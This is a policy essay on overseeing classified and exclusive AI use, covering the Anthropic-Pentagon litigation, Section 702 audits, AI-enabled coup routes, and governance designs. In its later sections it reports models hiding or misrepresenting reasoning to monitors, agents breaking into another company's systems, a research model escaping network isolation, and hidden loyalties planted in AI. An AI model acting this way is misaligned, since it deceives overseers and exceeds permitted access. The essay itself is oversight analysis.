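Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how they reached different results:

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
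| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

In Washington, the government's evidence included the experience of researchers at one agency, whose questions Claude would not answer. It also included a warning from Anthropic that a possible military operation would break the company's terms. The majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. The judges wrote that the question under this law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

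Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its limits is not a supply-chain risk under this law, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin had found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government.

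For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

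### Should the maker be able to refuse?

The Pentagon has good reason not to depend on a tool whose maker can refuse. A commander can't renegotiate a contract in the middle of an operation, and voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's board. Running the AI on a disconnected server only partly solves this. The company can't switch off a copy it has delivered, but it trains the next version, which could refuse requests the current one accepts.

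Anthropic can reply that "any lawful purpose" allows more than most people would expect. US agencies can buy Americans' personal data from commercial brokers, a practice that civil-liberties groups want Congress to stop. The quantity of data used to give people some protection because no agency had enough analysts to read it all, but a model could compile a profile of everyone in it. A company that knows how often its model makes mistakes also has a reason not to let it choose whom to kill.

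Both sides can be partly right, since the government is free to buy from someone else and the company is free to decline to sell. Hegseth went further by making contractors stop using Claude in their work for the department. The fear of a sudden refusal is a much better reason to ban Claude from a missile guidance system than to ban a contractor from drafting a manual with it. Punishing a supplier that states its limits openly also gives other suppliers a reason to keep theirs quiet.

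Neither outcome would provide much oversight. A company that can't see classified queries can only train its model in advance to refuse certain kinds of request. It can't tell whether a lawyer approved a particular question or what the agency did with the answer.

### The rules for AI

Few rules deal specifically with AI in national security. President Biden issued the most detailed American rules in October 2024, in a framework attached to a national-security memorandum. The framework forbids some uses, such as taking people out of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and requires agencies to list their "high-impact" uses every year and assess the risks. President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order in January 2025 but left the memorandum in place at the time. A separate Pentagon directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous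 weapons. A president can change any of these rules without Congress's approval.

The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a government or a company uses them. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, so French law governs a French military analyst's question to a French model. If the army lent the same system to the police to investigate ordinary crimes, the Act would apply.

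OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026) argues that small teams using "paper-era methods" can't review systems that work at machine speed. OpenAI says it has no role in overseeing the government and shouldn't have one, but it offers oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits. It also plans to test tools that let authorised reviewers examine what officials asked a model, what it answered and which other tools it used. The overseers would keep control of the evidence and findings.

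Recording the model's use of tools makes sense because an agent does most of its work through them. But OpenAI also sells models to the agencies under review, and credits for the overseers would encourage them to depend on its products too. An inspector should be able to check OpenAI's model with another developer's model, which OpenAI promises to allow only "where feasible".

### Searching the Section 702 data

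The US already has detailed rules for one kind of secret question. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of chosen foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each person. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025. The data includes messages from Americans who were in touch with a target, and agencies can later search it for a particular American. These searches have caused most of the controversy.

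ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that coordinates US intelligence, sets out the rules. Any search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, and the person making it needs specific facts to support that belief. Each agency can search only its own holdings. The FBI, which investigates crime at home as well as spying, faces extra conditions:

- Staff must complete training every year.
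- The search system leaves Section 702 data out unless the user chooses to include it.
- Before searching for an American, the user must write down a reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer.
- A lawyer must approve any batch of searches run together.
- The Justice Department must audit every search for an American within 180 days.
- With narrow exceptions, nobody may search only for evidence of a crime.

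The FBI adopted several of these rules itself from 2021, and Congress put them into law in April 2024. The number of searches for Americans fell sharply. The first figure here comes from The Record and the rest from *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet:

| Year | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
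| 2025 | 7,413 |

Much of the 2021 total came from a few huge batches of searches for possible victims of foreign hackers, so the first drop exaggerates the change, though the later drop is still large. Searches rose 34% in 2025, which ODNI describes as rising "slightly". Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator on the intelligence committee, told colleagues that warrantless searches in the category covering politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI refused to explain why.

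The fact sheet puts the FBI's compliance with the rules at 98.9% and says officials reviewed every search. The Justice Department's inspector general found a similar rate, 98.6%, for the year to April 2025. But the inspector general found the FBI's internal auditing office understaffed and would not conclude that the bureau's problems were "entirely in the past", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026) reports that in 2025 the FBI closed an office that monitored for abuses.

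### The searches nobody counted

These audits cover only what the agencies record as a search. Suppose an FBI agent calls up all the collected messages of a foreign official. That search names no American, so it needs no special approval. The agent then filters the results to show only the official's messages with an engineer in Ohio. This brings up the same messages as a search for the engineer would. But for a time the FBI did not count such filtering as a search, so agents needed no written reason for it and auditors did not review it.

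The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, gives a mild account of this, based on a federal privacy board's report. Officials did not at first consider filtering a separate search, but the Justice Department decided that it was one, and the FBI now records and restricts it accordingly. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, says that the department shut down one FBI tool but let the bureau use another like it, and that the NSA and CIA reportedly had similar tools. It argues that nobody can take the reported improvement in compliance at face value, because these searches went unaudited. That seems right on either account, since a compliance rate doesn't cover searches that are missing from the records.

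An AI model would make this gap much wider. An analyst could ask about the foreign official and then type, "What did the person in Ohio want?" The model might also focus on the engineer without being asked while writing a summary. A rule that covered only the analyst's first question would miss both. For AI, the duty to give a reason should apply whenever the system retrieves or singles out an American's messages, whether a person or the model decided to do it.

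Reviewing every search about an American would create a lot of work. If analysts asked a model 1,000 questions a day, the model ran 50 searches for each, and one search in a hundred concerned an American, auditors would have 500 searches a day to review. The FBI's reported total of such searches for 2025 averages about 20 a day. Software could sort the searches, but a person would still have to decide whether the reason for each was good enough.

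Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, the day after the House rejected a short extension. Collection continues because a court approved another year of it in March, and companies must comply until that approval expires on 17 March 2027 (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has testified that the lapse caused no substantial drop in collection but that companies might start refusing to comply. Some members of both parties want to renew the law before the new Congress begins in January, but by mid-November they had not decided whether to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill.

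Reformers want agents to get a warrant before they search for an American. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal judge in New York held that some past searches had needed one, in a ruling released in 2025. Supporters of the programme argue that getting a warrant would take too long and that agents often search before they have enough evidence for one. The FBI also made 786 of the 2025 searches mainly to protect the person named, for example as a possible victim of hacking. A warrant rule with exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent would address part of these concerns. It would not help foreigners abroad, who have no warrant protection. A 2022 executive order does give people of every nationality some safeguards and lets those in qualifying countries file complaints.

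### The secret court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the rules for Section 702. It has 11 federal judges, chosen by the chief justice. Once a year the government submits the kinds of intelligence it wants, along with its procedures for choosing targets and searching the results. The judges decide whether the procedures satisfy the law and the Constitution, but don't approve each target or search. They also review every breach the government reports. They usually hear only the government's side, but can appoint outside experts to argue for privacy or explain the technology.

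The court sometimes refuses. In February 2025 it rejected a new programme on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not protect Americans' information strictly enough. The agencies changed the procedures, and the court approved the programme in April.

Judges who sit in secret can also create secret law by deciding what a statute means in an opinion the public can't read. Congress therefore requires the government to review significant opinions for release, and in 2024 it set a deadline of 180 days. The government met that deadline in 2025, publishing the February refusal on the 180th day and a March opinion renewing the main programme two days early.

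The disclosure requirement failed in 2026. On 17 March the court issued an opinion that reportedly objected to the filters and ordered the agencies to rebuild them, while allowing collection to continue for another year. Eight days later the government issued its fact sheet with the 98.9% figure. The deadline for publishing the opinion passed on 13 September, and by late October the government had published neither the opinion nor a summary. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. The government was reportedly appealing, which might explain some delay, but Todd Blanche, now the attorney general, had told senators in July that he expected to meet the deadline. Meanwhile, Congress was debating whether to renew the law and could not discuss the opinion in public.

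A similar court could approve an agency's procedures for consulting AI. It could decide which databases a model may search, when the model must stop for approval and what the model's log must contain. The court would need a technical adviser in every important case, since judges can't otherwise tell whether a log leaves out part of the model's work. If the court published its interpretations of the law, the public could learn, for instance, whether a model's summary of someone's messages counts as a search, without learning whose messages they were.

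The surveillance court couldn't simply take on oversight of these questions, because its authority comes from a surveillance statute and many classified questions involve no surveillance of Americans. An agency that asks a model how to disable a foreign power station needs good advice on the laws of war, but no court reviews the question. Any new duty to publish would also need a better enforcer, because the officials who missed the 2026 deadline were the ones the opinion might embarrass. Congress could let the court release its own summary if the government missed the deadline, after giving officials a short time to point out anything that would expose a source.

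### Ultra and its couriers

In the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine and other devices. The Allies called the resulting intelligence Ultra. It was often accurate, and its existence was kept secret because the Germans could have cut it off by changing their ciphers. The British therefore had to control who saw the intelligence and what those people did with it.

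Each headquarters had a short list of people who could receive Ultra decrypts. Small teams called Special Liaison Units received the messages in their own ciphers, showed them to the people on the list, then took them back and destroyed them. Recipients were not supposed to go anywhere the enemy might capture them. They also could not act on Ultra alone if doing so would give it away. For example, before attacking a supply convoy that Ultra had revealed, the British would let the Germans see a reconnaissance plane, so they would think the plane had found the convoy. Early in the war, officials disguised the decrypts as reports from an invented spy called Boniface.

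The system kept the secret from Germany until the end of the war and from the public until the 1970s. It did not stop John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park and had passed every check, from giving decrypts to the Soviet Union, then an ally.

Restricting the answers could also make people misunderstand them. In July 1942 Admiral Dudley Pound, the head of the Royal Navy, had to decide whether the German battleship *Tirpitz* was about to attack an Arctic convoy called PQ 17. He asked an intelligence officer, Norman Denning, for an assurance that the ship was still in harbour. Denning thought it was, because he had seen none of the signals he would expect if it had left, but he couldn't promise. Pound ordered the convoy to scatter. The escorting captains got the order without the reasoning, assumed that *Tirpitz* was close, and left the merchant ships. *Tirpitz* was still in Norway. The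 convoy lost 24 merchant ships to submarines and aircraft, most of them after it scattered.

If a classified AI answer puts the chance of an attack at 30% and an officer passes on only an order to prepare, the people who receive the order may think the attack is certain. Everyone who must act on the answer should be told its probability and the main reasons for it, even if the source stays secret.

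The liaison units are a better model for AI. Their officers worked beside a general but answered to London, so the general couldn't simply order them to relax the rules. An agency could likewise give control of its AI logs and the delivery of sensitive answers to staff who don't report to the people asking the questions. An AI custodian would need to protect the source, as the wartime units did, and also protect the public from misuse of it, which was nobody's job then.

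Cover stories need a firm limit. Fooling the German navy about a convoy was legitimate. But in 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration had told agents to conceal intelligence tips by inventing another account of how they found the evidence, so defendants couldn't challenge the real source. An agency may need to hide from a foreign government that a model identified its missile factory, but it should never hide that from an inspector or a judge. If it prosecutes someone because of a model's answer, the defence also needs a way to test that answer.

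### One audited query

Suppose an intelligence analyst wants to know who is selling missile parts to a foreign official. The agency has already collected the official's messages under Section 702. An audited consultation could work like this:

1. **Request.** The analyst writes the question, the reason for it, the legal authority and the databases the model may search. The form also says who will receive the answer.
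2. **Approval.** A lawyer outside the analyst's team checks the request. The lawyer allows searches about the official but none aimed at Americans.
3. **Search.** The model runs on a disconnected server. The system records its version, its instructions, every search and every document it opens, and won't let it open anything else.
4. **Pause.** One seller turns out to be an engineer in Ohio. The system stops before it collects her messages together. The analyst gives specific facts suggesting that she is arranging a shipment, and the lawyer approves a second search. If the law required a warrant, the analyst would go to a judge at this point.
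5. **Answer.** The model names two likely sellers, with a probability for each and links to the messages it relied on. A second analyst reads those messages before anyone acts, because the model may have invented or misread something.
6. **Use.** The agency records what it did with the answer. If it uses a cover story abroad, the record says so.
7. **Storage.** A copy of the whole log goes to the inspector general as it is written, on a system the agency can't edit.
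8. **Review.** Within 180 days the inspector's staff check every search that involved an American and a random sample of the others. They look for messages that reached the answer without a recorded search, and rerun some questions on the same version of the model to see whether its answers change.
9. **Reporting.** The surveillance court and Congress learn of any breach. The public gets the number of searches and breaches, and any new interpretation of the law.

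In an emergency, the agency could search first and get approval within a day or two, as long as it marked the exception in the log. Inspectors should read all of those cases, since an agency in a hurry is more likely to make mistakes and an "emergency" is an easy excuse. They should also see the requests that lawyers refused, to check whether the analyst reworded the question and submitted it to someone else.

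The log would be extremely valuable to a foreign spy, and keeping a second copy makes theft more likely. The inspector could encrypt the copy and require two officials to open it together. Deleting the copy would leave the agency to audit itself.

The inspector also has to be hard to remove. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, including the Pentagon's. A successor who owed the job to the president might read the same log and report nothing. If the court and the congressional intelligence committees could also read the log directly, a president would have to silence more than one overseer.

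## What if only a few people can ask?

A small group with sole use of a superhuman AI could ask it how to get around the group's overseers, rivals and voters, and might keep whatever power it gained. Inspectors and judges can do little about people who get much better advice than they do. Companies and governments restrict access to keep dangerous answers from criminals and enemies, but each restriction also leaves fewer people able to ask.

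### How a few people could take over

Anyone who wants to seize a country normally needs a lot of help. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the taxes coming in, and lawyers have to find a pretext. Any of them can refuse or warn somebody. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this safeguard by doing the helpers' work, even in established democracies. They think the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects. They describe three routes:

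1. A leader replaces people with AI systems that obey only that leader.
2. Someone builds a hidden loyalty into AI systems that appear to serve everybody. If those systems help to train their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
3. Senior people in an AI company or a government keep for themselves an AI that is superhuman at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and breaking into computers.

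Exclusive access is dangerous even if the AI is a strict oracle. Suppose a president wants to stay in office after losing an election. With the best model to himself, he could ask which judges might accept a legal challenge, which generals would hesitate and what message would keep protesters at home. His advisers wouldn't hear the questions, so they couldn't leak them. He would still need people to carry out the plan, but he would approach fewer of them and know better how each would react.

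One AI project can gain exclusive access by pulling ahead of all the others. This could happen quickly once AI does most of the research. If AI made research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would be equal to 30 months of research at the old pace. A few people inside a company can also gain exclusive access, even if the company has no lead over its rivals. They can use the newest model months before customers get it, and without the refusals that customers meet.

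Dictators have often lost power when their soldiers or officials deserted them. A ruler whose army and police were AI systems might never face that, so such a regime could last much longer.

### Would better advice be enough?

A company with exclusive access to a brilliant model would get good advice, but it would still have no army, and the state could cut off its electricity. This is a strong objection to the idea that a company could seize power through exclusive access alone. The objection is weaker when the person with access is a head of state, who already has an army and mostly needs to know who will obey.

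Rivals might also catch up before the group could use its lead. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones. But outsiders can't measure the gap to models they don't know about, and four months would be a long time if research had sped up tenfold.

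Some people worry more about AI systems seizing power for themselves. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human coup would probably make this easier, because the plotter would have to trust the AI to take power and couldn't easily use other people to control it. That seems right, since the people a plotter excludes to avoid witnesses could have helped supervise the AI.

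Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share frontier models with several groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Rules are weakest against the person who enforces them. A chief executive could order an engineer to switch off the model's refusals and the query log, unless someone outside the executive's control also keeps a copy of the log. Using several suppliers limits the damage from a hidden loyalty in any one company's model. The Pentagon had four suppliers in 2025 but excluded one of them, Anthropic, the next year.

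The most direct remedy for exclusive access is to share it. If a president has a powerful model, the courts, the inspectors and the opposition in the legislature could have an equally good one and ask it what the president might be planning. This might add only a few thousand users, so it need not help many criminals. But it would give spies more accounts to steal, and it would fail if the groups with access colluded.

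### Models that never leave the company

The strongest models may soon be permanently off limits to the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who said Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They also said many employees no longer believe the unreleased models can be safely released. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. They were alarmed partly because the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

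A compromise would let outsiders benefit without using the full model. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications. A customer might get a proof or a repaired program but be unable to ask for anything else. That would keep most attackers away from the model, but it would also leave everyone else dependent on the few who could question it directly.

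Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of the model. Recent accidents support this. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that during testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because an internal research model had got around its network isolation, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). OpenAI now requires frontier training environments to be cut off from the internet.

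Better isolation would help prevent accidents like these, but it wouldn't stop an insider from misusing the model. Outsiders may not know the model exists. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company called it one of many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release, and said the improvement was smaller than the jump to Mythos earlier in the year.

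*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warned that a company could use AI internally to speed up its own research and accumulate power before anyone outside noticed. It recommended that companies extend their safety policies to internal models, decide which staff and which AI systems may use them, and share selected information with governments. According to thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, Apollo has since called for the government to receive reports on how much of their own development work the labs have automated. California already requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the public can't see these summaries.

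Neither kind of report would show what an executive asked the model on a particular day. Finding out would require a tamper-proof log like the one an inspector needs for classified queries.

### Five designs

At present, companies mostly decide who gets access. The main alternatives are a regulator created by statute, companies with shareholders around the world, an international body, and release to everyone.

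| Design | Who grants access? | Who sees the logs? | What must be public? | Who can overrule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company discretion | The company | Its staff and any evaluators it invites | Little beyond what existing laws require | The board; sometimes a government, using other laws |
| Statutory regulator | The company, unless the agency blocks the model | Company staff and evaluators placed inside the company | Serious incidents, but not sensitive details | The agency, and normally the courts |
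| Open global investment | The company, under the host government's rules | Company staff and anyone the host government requires | What investors need to know | Directors chosen by shareholders; the host government |
| International body | Member governments, jointly | The body's inspectors | What the treaty requires | A vote of members, though a powerful member could leave |
| Public release | Nobody has to | The company, or nobody if it publishes the weights | The model, but not people's queries | The company or a government, until the weights are public |

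### Company discretion

Companies know their own models best and can act without waiting for a law. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. It also now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research that would make later models more capable, according to Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

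The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. Safety research is exempt from the 14-day wait, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies. The post accepts that Anthropic moved something, because its share prospectus also disclosed a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Securities law therefore gives outsiders some assurance about facts that matter to investors, but much less about who asked an internal model what.

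A company can also change its promises. Under its revised safety policy, Anthropic will delay development when necessary, but only until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). There is a sensible reason for this, since a careful company that stops may let a careless one overtake it. But it makes the promise weakest in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

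*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September to police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since written that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that defects could endanger the public.

### A regulator with the power to block

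Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a US law on 30 November:

1. Developers assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test these models, and the government can block either their release or their internal use.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
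4. Developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve later ones.
5. An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that cross them without adequate safeguards.

Amodei names the AI testing centre at NIST as the agency, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The plan would also restrict a developer's use of its own model. He also wants blocking decisions to follow a defined process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The US framework, which is unpublished, gives outsiders no such assurance.

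David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would get rules that suit them. He argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs and that the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A law could exempt those models with a threshold. California and New York, for example, cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. This is a good reply as long as the threshold rises with the frontier, because cheaper computing would eventually push ordinary models over a fixed one.

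Sacks also disputes the evaluators' independence. In September, Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as the kind of group that should get desks and badges in AI companies. Sacks replied that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to Townhall. Under the November plan, the evaluators could be government employees. If private groups did the work, the agency could assign them to companies and pay them from a common levy, so that developers couldn't choose their own evaluators.

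thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but doubts that it has teeth. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much. Labs that have let evaluators in have also not given them everything an employee can see, partly to protect intellectual property. Evaluators who can't read the internal query log would probably miss an executive's misuse of the model.

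Others think the plan is too lenient. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei answers that a pause would not be feasible, that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and that companies can build it safely. His case against stopping unilaterally is reasonable, but it does not apply to a ban that China also accepted.

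None of the five principles requires a developer to share a model. A company could pass every test and keep the model to itself. An official who can block a model could also demand early use of it as a condition of approval, so the law would have to restrict the regulator's queries as well as the company's.

### Shareholders in every country

Bostrom proposed a different arrangement in a 2025 paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. Private companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, under the host government's rules. People, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them.

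Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November partly tests this idea. Index funds had to buy the shares when MSCI, which compiles lists of stocks, added them to its global indexes, so savers in many countries probably own a little of Anthropic without having chosen to. But most people in the world own no shares at all. Hot Air puts the company's value at about $1.5 trillion, which would be about $180 per person if divided equally among everyone in the world.

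Owning shares also doesn't give anyone the right to question an unreleased model or read its logs. If a Norwegian fund had owned a tenth of Anthropic in June, the US export directive would still have barred the fund's Norwegian staff from using Fable.

Bostrom defends the model by comparing it with realistic alternatives, such as a secret national project, which would give foreigners neither profits nor a vote. Foreigners would also have less reason to race against a company they partly owned, and the model could use existing company law instead of waiting for a treaty. The model is a plausible way to share the money from AI, but it leaves decisions about access to managers and the host government.

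### An international body

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. VandeHei and Allen report that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed it. A stronger treaty could create a joint body to decide who uses the most capable models.

One way to persuade the leading country to join is to give members votes in proportion to their investment. Intelsat, an organisation that ran communications satellites from 1964, did this, and the American member began with about 61% of the votes. Other countries got a satellite service that few could have built alone, although little could pass without American agreement.

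Governments may still refuse to let others decide who can question their best AI. In 1946 the US offered to put atomic energy under an international authority but would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the offer. Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that foreign officials, who aren't bound by the First Amendment, could use an international AI regime to restrict what AI systems may say.

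A narrower body could avoid much of this by inspecting AI companies, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, without ruling on ordinary questions. Inspectors would be easier to accept than a joint laboratory, but they would still need access to Chinese and American data centres. A body that held the strongest model itself would have exclusive access too, so its staff would need outside auditors.

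### Release to everyone

If everyone can ask, no small group has the model to itself. Supporters of open access can also point to false alarms such as the one over GPT-2, which OpenAI held back when Amodei was its research director. Blaze Media notes that GPT-2 now looks primitive.

But one false alarm is poor evidence about models that can find thousands of software flaws. Releasing such a model also gives it to anyone who wants to attack a hospital. A company can reduce this danger by running the model on its own computers with filters. But it could then still cut people off and use an unfiltered version itself, so some of the exclusive access would return.

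Even publishing a model's weights wouldn't let everyone use it equally, because computing costs money, as OpenAI's work on the Millennium problems showed. A student and a company with a data centre could have identical copies of the model and get very different amounts of work from it.

### Countries without a frontier laboratory

Most governments can't build a frontier model or vote on the rules that American or Chinese leaders make. At present they are customers, and June's shutdown showed how quickly a customer can lose access. A regulator under US law might protect foreigners from a dangerous model, but it would answer to Congress.

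They have a few ways to protect themselves. A government can keep an open-weight model running on its own computers as a weaker backup. It can buy shares in an AI company, although 1% of Anthropic would cost about $15 billion, more than a tenth of what Kenya's economy produces in a year. The Netherlands and Taiwan can bargain better than most, because the world depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for advanced chips. Smaller countries could jointly offer electricity, data-centre sites or support for a treaty in exchange for guaranteed access.

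An international body would help countries without access most if it let them use the models as well as vote, because an annual vote does little for a health ministry that needs an answer during an epidemic.

### A vaccine and its pathogen

Suppose an unreleased model can design a vaccine against a strain of flu that doesn't exist yet, and can also design the strain. The skills overlap, because preparing a vaccine in advance means working out which changes would make the virus spread. A group with sole access to this model could vaccinate its own side and threaten everyone else with the new strain.

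A vaccine often takes much longer to test and authorise than to design. Moderna designed its covid vaccine in about two days in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it that December. An attacker would need laboratory skill but no clinical trials. Giving everyone the designs for a pathogen and its vaccine on the same day would therefore favour the attacker, at least for a disease like flu.

Under company discretion, the developer could run the model itself and give the vaccine design to manufacturers, so no customer could ask the model for the pathogen. This might be the fastest route. But a few employees could still ask for the pathogen, and the public might never learn that the model could design it.

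Amodei's regulator could require biological tests before staff used the model, then allow approved vaccine work and block the rest. The 60-to-90-day wait wouldn't delay the vaccine, because it applies only to improving later models. If the agency had blocked the model entirely when an outbreak began, it would need an emergency procedure to reopen it. Anthropic said in September that its new models would interrupt 85% fewer medical or biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). That helps vaccine researchers, but a regulator should also check how many dangerous questions now get through the filters.

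Global shareholders would profit from the vaccine without necessarily receiving any of it. Rich countries bought most of the early covid vaccines, and owning Pfizer shares didn't get anyone's country doses sooner. The host government would have to make sharing doses a condition of the company's licence.

An international body would have a useful precedent. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to the World Health Organization because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesia couldn't afford. In 2011 the organisation's members agreed that manufacturers who receive such samples must promise vaccines or other help in a pandemic. A similar agreement could guarantee doses to countries that gave up any claim to the pathogen design. Acting quickly would be difficult, since the argument over publishing the two H5N1 papers took about six months.

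If the model were released publicly, a laboratory in Nairobi could use it to design the vaccine without anyone's permission, but a terrorist could also ask it for the pathogen. A company that served the model could try to filter out the terrorist's request, but no one could enforce that filter once the weights were published.

Whoever controlled the model could publish the vaccine recipe without the full pathogen design. A flu vaccine may need only one or two of the virus's proteins, so the recipe would leave out most of the genome. But a skilled virologist could still learn from those proteins some of the changes that make the new strain dangerous, so someone would have to check the recipe before publication.
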